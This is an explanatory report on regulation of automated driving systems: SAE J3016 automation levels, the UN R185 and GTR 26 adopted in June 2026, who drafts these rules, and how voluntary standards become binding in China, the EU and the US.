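# Standards and type approval for automated driving systems, and how they define safe driving

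## What automated driving rules regulate, and the terms they use

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving for a sustained period, within stated conditions. Robotaxis use these systems, as do a few private cars that let the person in the driver's seat look away from the road in certain traffic. Vehicle rules for an ADS set what the manufacturer has to prove about the system, and whether a public authority checks the proof before the vehicle goes on sale or only steps in later. An ADS also has to comply with traffic law, a separate body of rules that governs how anyone may behave on the road.

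Much of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known by its number, J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, wrote this edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

### The driving task and its limits

SAE International calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". It includes steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying whatever is around the car, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals so that others notice the car. For example, a robotaxi is performing the dynamic driving task when it slows behind a cyclist, waits for a gap and indicates before passing. The task excludes "strategic" choices, such as the destination and departure time, which a robotaxi leaves to its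 passenger.

The definition of an ADS includes the word "sustained", so automatic emergency braking, which acts for only a second or two, does not count as driving automation. Neither does conventional cruise control, which holds a speed but does not respond to the car in front.

The robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive, in this case the city centre, mapped streets and no snow. Domains vary widely. SAE International gives the examples of a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along one set route to a warehouse 30 miles away. A system has a single domain, however many conditions define it, and all of them must hold at once, so a dry, well-lit street two blocks past the city-centre boundary is outside the robotaxi's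 domain. The limits often reflect what the technology can do, but a company may also set them for business reasons, such as where the revenue is.

Suppose it starts to snow halfway to the station. Steady snow puts the robotaxi outside its domain, though a brief change in conditions doesn't always count as leaving it. For example, SAE International describes a motorway system that handles a short stretch of faded lane markings by following its map or the car ahead. In steady snow the robotaxi can't continue, and nobody on board is responsible for taking over. The system therefore has to perform what engineers call the fallback, which means pulling out of traffic if it can and stopping. J3016 calls the resulting stable stop a minimal risk condition, while the newer UN rules call it a mitigated risk condition.

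Other systems rely on a person for this. The person in the driver's seat, called a fallback user, may stop watching the road but has to stay ready to drive when the system issues a request. Under J3016, such a system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing the request.

Robotaxi companies also employ people who help the cars remotely. If a car stops for an object in its lane and a remote worker sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag, the worker can tell the system to go ahead. SAE International calls this remote assistance, because the ADS still does all the driving. If the worker steers or brakes the car in real time, it is remote driving, and the worker is the driver.

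### The six levels

J3016 sorts driving features into six levels according to who does which part of the work.

- Level 0, no driving automation: the human does all the driving, even if the car gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system handles either steering or speed, but not both at once, while the driver does the rest and supervises.
- Level 2, partial driving automation: the system handles both steering and speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
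- Level 3, conditional driving automation: the system performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain, and a fallback user has to be ready to take over.
- Level 4, high driving automation: the system performs the whole task and the fallback too, within its domain, so that anyone on board is a passenger.
- Level 5, full driving automation: the system does the same without a limited domain, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage.

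The robotaxi in the example is at Level 4. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. SAE International uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but regulators ordinarily use it for any system that a human has to supervise while remaining the driver, which includes Level 2.

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. The same car might offer Level 2 on a country road and Level 4 in a car park. The level also describes the division of roles that the manufacturer designed, however people use the feature. Someone who negligently reads a book while a Level 1 system controls the speed is still the driver.

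Even specialists can confuse Levels 2 and 3. UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), on automated lane keeping, covers Level 3 systems, which drive the car while the human looks away. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, wrongly groups R157 with the rules for driver assistance, which ends at Level 2.

### Standards, regulations and guidance

J3016 is a technical standard, which is a document from a standards body that sets out definitions, requirements or methods. J3016 contains only definitions and explanation. SAE International states at the front that the "use of this document is entirely voluntary", so a company can invent its own level names without breaking an SAE rule.

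A regulation has legal force. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), the 2026 rules for automated driving systems, an approval authority must refuse approval to a vehicle that does not meet them.

Guidance has less legal weight than regulations or standards, though engineers may spend a good deal of time with it. For R185, it is a Guidance and Interpretation Document, which explains how to apply the requirements so that authorities in different countries interpret them the same way. It adds no duties. The three kinds of text refer to one another, and a voluntary standard can end up having legal effect, as the approval procedure shows.

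### Type approval and self-certification

In type approval, a public authority certifies, before sale, that a type of vehicle or system meets the rules. One approval covers every unit built to that type. The procedure is set out in the 1958 Agreement, the treaty under which UN Regulations are made (United Nations, 2016).

A manufacturer submits an application, with an information document about the type, to the approval authority of a country that applies the regulation. The authority can do the testing and inspection itself or designate an outside organisation, called a technical service, to do it on its behalf, but the authority remains responsible. *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, from Germany's car industry association (VDA), describes the usual division of labour, in which an independent test institution writes a report and the public authority issues the approval based on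 it.

The tests cover one vehicle, but the factory may build a hundred thousand. Before granting approval, the authority must therefore also verify that the manufacturer has procedures to keep production in line with the approved type. It may accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the voluntary general standard for quality management, as satisfying this first assessment. Once the authority has granted the approval and its marking, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle it sells is identical to the approved type. It also keeps checking products at agreed intervals and keeps the results on file for up to ten years. This whole process is called conformity of production.

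If a country finds that approved vehicles on its market do not match the approved type or the regulation, it notifies the authority that granted the approval, which must have the fault corrected. For a breach of the technical requirements, the authority has three months to do this, and the deadline can be extended once by up to three months. If the fault remains after that, the authority must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. Other countries may ban the sale and use of the vehicles until the fault is corrected.

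Under self-certification, the manufacturer itself certifies that each product meets the rules, "without any preliminary administrative control" in the treaty's words. Authorities may take samples from the market afterwards. The United States uses this system. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that manufacturers must still meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards in order to sell, and that federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective. Such standards suit self-certification because a company that judges its own product first needs a test with a clear result. This may help explain why a rule like R185, which relies on an authority's judgement of a manufacturer's evidence, is harder to adopt in the American system.

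### The agreements of 1958 and 1998

Two treaties turn national vehicle rules into international ones. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, administers both.

Under the 1958 Agreement, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. If one country's authority approves a vehicle type under a UN Regulation, every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval for its own market without further testing, documentation or marking. A country may keep its own national rules, but it must accept the UN approval as an alternative to them. Each country chooses which regulations to apply. It can start applying one with 60 days' notice and stop with a year's notice, and it can declare on joining that it will apply none. A new regulation needs a four-fifths majority of those present and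 voting. The UN Secretary-General then notifies the members, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), in force since August 2000, produces templates for national rules. A Global Technical Regulation (GTR) passes only by consensus, so a single member can block it by objecting, provided that it explains its objection in writing within 60 days. Passing a GTR doesn't change any country's law. A country that voted for it must put it through its own rule-making process and try to decide quickly, but may reject it if it gives its reasons. A country that hasn't decided after a year must report its progress every year until it does. Governments may also keep or adopt stricter rules. The treaty doesn't oblige countries to accept each other's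 approvals, and they can use the template with either type approval or self-certification.

The duty to accept foreign approvals is probably a bigger obstacle to the United States joining the 1958 Agreement than self-certification is. A country that requires no official approval at home would have to accept approvals issued abroad. According to VDA, self-certification is incompatible with type approval, which "fundamentally" bars the United States from the Agreement. That is a little too strong, because the Agreement's current text mentions self-certification as an alternative procedure, and Australia is a member although it issues no type approvals. Australia's delegate pointed this out in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of an independent index of UN vehicle documents.

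The United States, China and Canada work through the 1998 Agreement, while the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply UN Regulations under the older 1958 Agreement. China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's own regulation builds on the draft global technical regulation (GTR) and adds more detailed provisions.

### From 2015 to the 2026 rules

WP.29 needed about eleven years to get from its first programme on automated driving to rules for cars without a driver.

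- 2015: The programme begins. Canada's delegate later recalled two early strands, an informal group on intelligent transport and automated driving, and work on automatic steering in the working party responsible for brakes.
- June 2018: WP.29 sets up a working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA. Its main job, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, is to develop common performance requirements and assessment methods.
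- June 2019: Japan presents revisions to a framework document on behalf of China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019) records. The document guides later work on Levels 3 to 5.
- June 2020: WP.29 adopts R157, the first UN regulation under which an authority can approve a system that drives while the human looks away.
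- January 2026: GRVA agrees on two parallel drafts for automated driving systems in general, one for each treaty.
- 24 June 2026: WP.29 adopts both, as R185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) under the 1998 Agreement. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the date.

At the same session, WP.29 amended roughly ninety older regulations so that they can be applto vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. R185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and quadricycles (light four-wheeled vehicles).

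The new rules, GTR 26 and R185, fall under separate treaties and take effect differently. GTR 26 entered the UN's register on the day of the vote, and countries that voted for it but are still undecided about adopting it owe their first progress reports by August 2027. For R185, the vote on 24 June started a six-month period in which members can object, which cannot end before late December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation would enter into force in "roughly one month", which fits neither treaty. At least two rounds of amendments to both texts are already expected, according to a request, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, to extend the drafting group's mandate.

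## Who writes the standards and regulations

Private standards bodies write most of the voluntary standards, and governments adopt the UN regulations, but engineers from many of the same companies work on both. The bodies differ mainly in who may join the drafting and who votes on the final text.

### The standards bodies

If the company behind the robotaxi wants to change a definition in an ISO standard, it has to work through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, because only these bodies can be members of ISO, one per country. The company joins a committee at its national body and persuades it to send one of the company's engineers to an ISO working group. The working group writes the first drafts, and its engineers contribute in a personal capacity. Countries then comment on a draft and vote on a later version, with one vote each. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of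 the votes from countries active in the ISO committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

SAE International's technical committees are easier to join. Engineers join as individuals and formally speak for themselves, not their employers. In practice, engineers whose employers pay for their time and travel are likely to consider their employers' interests. The committee writes the text and votes on it, and then a senior council approves it. SAE's committee on on-road automated driving wrote J3016.

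UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the UL 4600 standard on safety cases, tries to balance its panels among interests such as manufacturers, users, regulators and testing firms. Under the American accreditation rules, no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats when the subject is safety. IEEE, an association of engineers, drafts standards in open working groups, then puts each finished draft to a larger balloting group, also balanced by interest. At least 75% of that group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. Balancing has limits, because a carmaker and a company that sells it software may count as separate interests even when they want the same wording.

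In China the state is much more directly involved in drafting. A subcommittee for intelligent and connected vehicles, SAC/TC114/SC34, prepares the national standards under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CATARC, a state-owned vehicle research centre, runs the secretariat. Companies help write the drafts within a programme that the ministry directs.

### From a proposal to a UN vote

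Non-governmental organisations may speak in WP.29, but only governments vote. The organisations take part "in a consultative capacity", according to *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), a handbook from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. In UN usage, non-governmental organisations include industry associations as well as safety groups. They can give technical advice, pay for tests and share the results, and propose the wording of regulations. Most are accredited by the UN's Economic and Social Council, and others can ask WP.29's coordinating committee for permission to take part. Between six and fifteen usually attend a session, which the public may also watch.

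The 2026 rules began in March 2024 with a request to write a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists the request as a joint paper from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. Such requests go first to the coordinating committee, where the EU, Japan and the US have seats by right, and then to WP.29, which assigns the work to one of its working parties. WP.29 assigned automated driving to GRVA, and an informal working group under GRVA drafted the rules. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the group's Japanese co-chair counted eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings over two years. GRVA finished revising the drafts in May 2026. In June they went to WP.29 and then to two committees made up only of governments, one for each treaty.

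Few disagreements remained by the time of the vote on GTR 26. Twelve parties voted for it and none against, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Votes on UN Regulations also tend to be one-sided. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 35 of the 62 countries applying a different regulation were present for a 2026 vote on it, and all 35 voted in favour.

The EU has a lot of weight in these votes. Under UNECE's *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (1999), it votes in place of its member states, with one vote for each member taking part, currently up to 27. Four-fifths of 35 is 28, so if all 27 EU members were among the 35 countries present, the EU needed only one more country to pass the text and could have blocked it alone.

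The EU decides its position shortly before the session. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) reached the Council, which represents the member states, on 1 June, about three weeks before the vote. The Commission recommended supporting the whole June package, including new rules on tyre wear and liquid hydrogen. A government that wants different wording therefore has to ask for it much earlier, in GRVA or the informal group.

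R185 still has to get through a six-month objection period. That period runs from the official notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, not the June vote, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

### Who does the drafting

Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the UK and the US co-chaired the informal group. Canada, China and the US don't belong to the 1958 Agreement, so half the co-chairs had no vote on R185. They had a reason to take part because the group wrote R185 and GTR 26 in parallel, with the same technical requirements.

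The group's four secretaries came from outside government, and none was a safety or consumer group. They were the American Automotive Policy Council (AAPC), which represents American carmakers; JASIC, a Japanese centre for vehicle standards; OICA, the international association of carmakers; and SAE International.

A new workshop on putting the rules into practice, which first met on 15 October 2026, has a similar arrangement. Canada, France and Japan chair it, and its secretaries come from OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents German testing and inspection companies. GlobalAutoRegs describes the secretary's job as administrative support, but participants also send their questions and agenda items to the secretariat, and the workshop may propose amendments to the regulations. Carmakers need approvals and testing companies earn fees from assessing vehicles, so both have a financial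 interest in how the workshop interprets the rules, though that doesn't mean they misuse the job.

The papers submitted to the informal group roughly show who proposes wording. This table compares the December 2025 session in Tokyo, the last before GRVA reviewed the drafts, with the October 2026 session in Sydney, where the group planned the next phase. The counts come from the lists in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* and its later index, and exclude agendas and other papers that have no named author or come from the group itself.

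| Submitted by | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 7 | 11 |
| Governments with the European Transport Safety Council | 0 | 9 |
| OICA, alone or with the parts suppliers' association CLEPA | 5 | 0 |
| SAE International | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

From late January to December 2025, the UK put its name to 26 papers on the two regulations and related work, OICA and CLEPA to 18, China to 13 and SAE International to seven. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, put its name to one, written with the Netherlands. Industry and SAE International wrote more than half of the named papers at the session when the text was nearly final, but none at the session when the group was planning new work, so neither session is representative on its own.

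These numbers measure activity better than influence. Many papers have no named author, and one paper may correct a phrase while another contains a whole draft. The UK's 26 papers include a draft of the common safety provisions.

### How much influence industry has

The best-known study of private rule-making of this kind is *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They argue that technical standards produce winners and losers, even when everyone involved discusses them as engineering. To influence a standard, they say, companies need money and expertise, but they also have to hear about a proposal early and present a common position, which is easier in countries with a well-coordinated national standards system. They found that this often gave European firms an advantage over American ones. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence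 Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly warned that the draft law would leave choices about values to private standards bodies, where civil society groups have little experience or capacity to take part.

The UN work on automated driving was expensive to follow. GlobalAutoRegs lists 278 documents for 2025, and the group met that year in Petten, Tokyo, Helsinki and Vancouver. A small safety charity probably can't assign engineers to this for years, as a carmakers' association can. The US delegate openly acknowledged industry's help after the vote on GTR 26, thanking the AAPC "for their leadership in the development of the regulations".

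Defenders of the process can reply that industry has the expertise. Carmakers and software companies run the simulations, own the test vehicles and know how the systems fail, so a rule on simulation written without them might be impossible to apply. Governments also chair the groups and hold all the votes, though the votes come after the drafting, when almost nobody objects. Their ability to withhold agreement earlier protects them more, because the terms of reference for the informal group's second phase call for decisions by consensus.

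Industry wording can enter the rules through proposals like one from OICA, which clarified the requirements for keeping the data that manufacturers use to validate simulations. The informal group agreed on the content but left it out of the drafts. GRVA's experts noticed the omission in May 2026 and put it back. At the same meeting, they postponed a proposal from another organisation, Sentient Futures, to count animals as road users. The cases differ because the group had already accepted OICA's wording, while the animal proposal would have changed a basic definition a month before the vote.

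The safety groups' most detailed wording concerns the handover from the system to a person. ETSC joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in submitting nine papers on it for the October 2026 session. Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway signals the person in the driver's seat to take over while they are watching a film on its screen. Under the proposals, the car would have to stop the film at once and keep signalling with a light and with sound or vibration. If the person didn't respond, the warnings would get stronger. The car would give up control gradually, and if time ran out before the person was ready, it would have to bring itself to a safe stop.

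OICA and CLEPA submitted no competing text at that session, so it wasn't a direct contest between two versions. The papers do suggest that a safety group can get detailed wording considered when governments also sign it. But they came after WP.29 had adopted the regulations, so their sponsors now need a consensus to change the adopted text. The second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

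Industry groups submit competing text when a proposal would cost them money. In September 2026, GRVA was considering a proposal to have one authority both certify a manufacturer's management systems and approve its vehicles. OICA, CLEPA and CLCCR, an association of body and trailer builders, objected that companies would need two or three approvals of the same management system. They proposed wording that would let authorities agree among themselves on the use of a certificate.

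On this evidence, industry had far more capacity than safety groups to shape the text before adoption. The evidence doesn't show that companies got rules they wanted over governments' objections. Showing that would require tracing disputed paragraphs from draft to draft and identifying who conceded.

### Competition between countries

Governments also compete over the drafting, partly because a global rule that resembles a country's own plans is convenient for its manufacturers. Two days after the vote, China's state news agency Xinhua reported the industry ministry's announcement of the new rules in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Xinhua credited China with "leading the drafting of the regulation's core contents" and said China had shared test data and submitted dozens of technical proposals.

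China was clearly active. It submitted 13 papers in 2025, nine of them within about a week in June, before a single session. Those nine covered central matters such as driving behaviour, conduct after a collision and the definition of an ordinary traffic situation. The figure of "dozens" is plausible if it includes earlier years and comments on other people's drafts. The claim that China led is harder to accept, because it was one of six co-chairs and the UK submitted twice as many papers in 2025. François Guichard, the UN official who is GRVA's secretary, was more restrained, calling China's role "significant and constructive" in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

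Even so, China's presence is growing. It holds a vice-chair of GRVA, and in June 2026 the coordinating committee authorised SAE China, the country's society of automotive engineers, to take part, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

SAFE (2026), a US advocacy group, told the road safety agency NHTSA in February that without active engagement the United States could become a "rule-taker", adopting standards that deepen its dependence on foreign supply chains. It also objected to parts of the draft, arguing that standardised data access and reporting after deployment could help others spy on or copy American systems.

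The warning does not fit GTR 26 well. The United States co-chaired the drafting, two of the four secretaries came from American organisations, and one American objection would have stopped the regulation. The United States may still decline to adopt it. American companies could still face pressure to follow rules written elsewhere, but that pressure would come from the countries where they want to sell cars.

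## How a technical standard becomes a legal requirement

Standards are voluntary until a government, a customer or a court attaches consequences to them. A government can reissue a standard as mandatory, cite it or copy its wording in a law, or name it in official guidance. Cities and customers can demand compliance in permits and contracts, and judges can use a standard to decide whether a company took enough care. One standard may apply to a robotaxi company in several of these ways at once.

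### Reissuing a voluntary standard as mandatory

In China, the state issues both voluntary and mandatory national standards, so it can make a voluntary standard mandatory. The table is based on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Its author compiled the guide with language models, checked it with experts in China and describes it as not authoritative.

| Prefix | Kind of standard | Legal force | Example |
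|---|---|---|---|
| GB | National, mandatory | Products must comply | GB 44497-2024, data recording |
| GB/T | National, recommended | Voluntary | GB/T 40429-2021, levels of automation |
| GB/Z | National guiding document | Advice | Drafts on driving systems that use AI |
| GA/T, YD/T and others | Sectoral, from a ministry | Voluntary | GA/T 2388-2026, safe conduct in road tests |
| DB | Local | Voluntary, within one region | Numbers beginning DB11, for Beijing |
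| T/ | Group, from an association | Voluntary | T/CTS 30-2025, police handling of crashes |
| Q/ | Enterprise | A company's own | None listed |

A company may not make, sell or import a product that does not meet a mandatory national standard, and no other kind of standard may set technical requirements lower than the mandatory standard's.

In 2024 China issued GB/T 44721-2024, a recommended standard on the safety of automated driving systems. On 30 July 2026 it published a mandatory replacement, GB 44721-2026, which covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars and goods vehicles and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The industry ministry will enforce it through type approval, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Companies won't be able to sell a vehicle that doesn't meet the new standard,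 whereas ignoring the 2024 version was only a commercial risk.

The standard's content changed as well as its label. The ministry says the new text covers all the core technical requirements of GTR 26. The new text also makes three standards more important, though they are still voluntary. Independent testers will organise their track, road and simulation tests around GB/T 41798, GB/T 44719 and GB/T 47025, so a manufacturer that wants approval has good reason to follow them.

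A draft mandatory standard on vehicle data security would likewise replace the recommended Chinese standard GB/T 44464-2024. The draft is open for comment until 19 December 2026, and its proposed start date is July 2028. A recommended Chinese standard can therefore be an early version of a requirement that manufacturers will later have to meet.

### Citing a standard or copying its definitions

A law can also cite a standard. California's regulations on autonomous vehicles incorporate SAE International's J3016 by reference, so its text is part of the rule even though the state doesn't reprint it. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards incorporate many SAE test procedures in the same way.

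If a rule cites the 2021 edition of a standard, a revision in 2027 has no legal effect until the government amends the rule. If the rule cites the standard without a date, the engineers who revise it can change a legal duty without a vote by any government. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Requests for guidance on the use of private standards in UN Regulations* (2011), the chair of the working party on brakes told WP.29 in 2011 that UN Regulations contain both kinds of citation. The carmakers' association OICA recommended deciding case by case, which keeps some flexibility but relies on governments to notice each time whether they are handing over control of the text.

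Copying a standard's wording into law avoids this problem but can create a second version of a definition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, repeats the definition of the dynamic driving task in SAE International's J3016 almost word for word, including the exclusion of "trip scheduling". Under J3016, however, a system can be an ADS whether or not its operational design domain is limited, while the EU's definition of an ADS requires "a specific operational design domain". A Level 5 system, which has no limited domain, therefore meets J3016's definition but might not meet the EU's. The difference has had little practical effect so far because nobody sells a Level 5 car.

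A definition copied from a technical standard into law can also serve a purpose it wasn't written for. China published a draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law in August 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* points out that the draft's definition of an automated vehicle closely follows GB/T 40429, because it depends on whether the system performs the entire dynamic driving task. Engineers devised this distinction to classify products, but the draft would use it to help decide who is responsible for a traffic violation. If a car runs a red light while a driver assistance system is steering, the ordinary rules apply and the driver is responsible. If an automated driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it proved that the function had nothing to do with the violation.

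The same draft would require automated vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules, but it leaves the details to later measures. A planned mandatory standard with test methods, open for comment since September 2026, appears intended to supply those details.

### Naming standards in official guidance

R185 leaves much to the approval authority's judgement. Japan's delegate told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). To decide whether a company's hazard analysis is good enough, the authority therefore needs something to compare it with.

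The Guidance and Interpretation Document can name standards that a company could use. In the first half of 2026, its drafters had put two Chinese standards in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that has not yet been agreed. These were GB/T 34590, on hazards from faults, and GB/T 43267, on hazards that arise without a fault. A proposal at the July session, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would remove the brackets and includes an explanation of the Chinese prefixes for foreign readers. Both standards are Chinese adaptations of ISO standards, so including them would let a Chinese company refer a foreign authority to the standards that the company's engineers already use at home.

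Another proposal concerns safety performance indicators, the measurements that a manufacturer uses to see how safely its system drives. GlobalAutoRegs lists three SAE documents that it would add as resources:

- J3237, on metrics for assessing the dynamic driving task.
- J2944, on definitions of driving performance measures.
- J3197, on data loggers for automated driving systems.

It would also add two best-practice papers from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The list may still change, because WP.29 will not vote on the guidance before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

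None of this would oblige a company to use the named standards. A further proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would state that the document's examples are not exhaustive, definitive or compulsory, and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits. Companies still have a good reason to care about the list, because a system that follows a named standard might be easier to assess than an equally safe one that doesn't. The assessor knows what documents to expect, whereas a company that uses its own method has to explain it and then persuade the assessor that it is as good.

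Guidance can also settle what a requirement means. The version prepared for WP.29's November 2026 session adds that a system performing the driving task in "real time" may combine live sensor readings with stored information, such as a map. This gives some certainty to a company whose robotaxi depends on detailed maps, although the regulation's wording hasn't changed.

### Permits and contracts

A city or region can make compliance with a standard a condition of using its roads. In September 2026 Xinjiang, in western China, adopted rules that require automated vehicles being tested or demonstrated to record data under GB 44497-2024. The standard was already mandatory in China, but the permit rule probably matters for prototypes, which may not have gone through the approval needed for sale. A permit or public tender can also require compliance with a group standard, which is otherwise not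 binding.

A contract can make a standard binding on companies that never deal with a regulator. A carmaker that buys a radar sensor commonly requires the supplier to develop it under ISO 26262, the main standard on hazards from electronic faults, and the supplier may require the same of the firm that makes the chip. If the chip firm skips the required analysis, it has broken a contract rather than a law. The carmaker can refuse the part or claim damages, but a pedestrian hurt by the car usually can't sue on that contract.

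### Standards as evidence in court

After a crash, lawyers may use standards to argue about whether the manufacturer was careful enough. A manufacturer that ignored a widely used safety standard will have trouble explaining why. Following the standard gives it useful evidence, but in many legal systems that doesn't settle the case.

In the classic American example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the owner responsible even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Similarly, under federal law, complying with a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard does not exempt a car manufacturer from liability at common law, the law that courts develop through their decisions.

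In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in the case of a driver who blamed a stroke on side airbags that had gone off without a collision. The court held that a manufacturer must meet the latest state of science and technology when it puts a car on the market, even if the rest of the industry does less, and sent the case back for further fact-finding. By that reasoning, complying with an old standard might not protect the maker of an automated driving system if a safer design was already available when the car went on sale.

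Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. China's Product Quality Law has long defined a defect partly as a failure to meet national or sectoral safety standards, so GB 44721-2026 may affect Chinese court cases as well as approvals.

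Standards also influence what evidence exists. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court advised judges that they may order manufacturers and operators to hand over automated driving records needed to establish the cause of a crash. Those records will be more useful if the car stored the data that GB 44497-2024 requires.

### The legal status of R185 and GTR 26

R185 is not yet in force because its six-month objection period, which began on 30 July 2026, is still running. In the notice that opened the period, the United Nations calls the text a draft and prints the number 185 in square brackets.

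The regulation will be adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members, or about thirteen countries, object by then. Rejection seems unlikely, because the text already needed a four-fifths majority to pass in June. As of early December 2026, no authority can yet grant an approval under R185.

Under an earlier version of the Agreement, published by the United Nations, more than a third of the members had to object to block a regulation. The current version requires fewer objections and, as RoadSafe reported, raised the majority needed in the first vote from two-thirds to four-fifths. Both changes give more protection to countries in the minority, as does the rule that a regulation doesn't enter into force for a country that objected, or for one that agreed to the text but gave notice that it would not apply it yet.

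The EU publishes UN Regulations in its Official Journal, which completes their transposition into EU law, according to the European Commission (2025). The published versions are copies, and the EU's edition of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, carries a warning that only the original UN texts "have legal effect under international public law". To make a UN Regulation compulsory for new vehicles, the EU adds it to a list in its vehicle safety law.

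GTR 26 had no objection period, but it binds only governments, which must consider adopting it. NHTSA explains that a country may incorporate "parts or all" of it. Manufacturers do not have to comply with anything in it until a government acts.

China and the United States both voted for GTR 26. China then published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. The next day, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA asked for comments on updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, two of GTR 26's main subjects. Comments are due by July 2027, when the Chinese standard will already apply. The American guidance would not be legally binding even if NHTSA finishes it.

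### Why EU vehicle rules work differently from other product rules

For many products, such as toys, EU law sets only general safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard, called a harmonised standard, and then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A toy that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the toy satisfies the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Most toymakers follow the standard, but a manufacturer may use another method if it proves for itself that the toy is safe.

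This presumption doesn't apply to cars. The technical requirements are in EU regulations or in the UN Regulations that the EU applies, and a public authority decides whether a vehicle type meets them. If the robotaxi's manufacturer follows ISO 26262 perfectly, the authority can treat that as evidence, but it still has to decide whether the system is free of unreasonable risk. Private standards bodies therefore have less formal power over cars than over toys.

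The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties apply directly to most products that contain such AI, but Article 2(2) exempts vehicles from nearly all of them. Instead, the Act amends the EU's vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes later rules on AI safety components in vehicles. A company building a driving system therefore has to comply with those future vehicle rules rather than directly with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

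The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has entered into force, according to a summer 2026 headline on Connected Automated Driving. The Commission's original proposal mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems and kept the special treatment of vehicles. Manufacturers should still check the final text, because the Parliament and the Council negotiated changes.

The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission free to copy a requirement closely or to conclude that the vehicle rules already cover it. Standards for AI may also enter vehicle rules through the UN. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested to a UN group on AI that manufacturers should have an audited AI management system. Its paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, aligns the idea with ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI, and with the ISO standards on vehicle hazards.

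### The dispute over paid standards

R185 is free to read, but some of the standards that engineers will use to comply with it are not. SAE International offers J3016 as a free download. ISO charges for its 2025 specification, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, and states in it that ISO publications are "licensed, not sold". This matters more when a standard starts to function as law, because people then have to pay to find out what the law requires.

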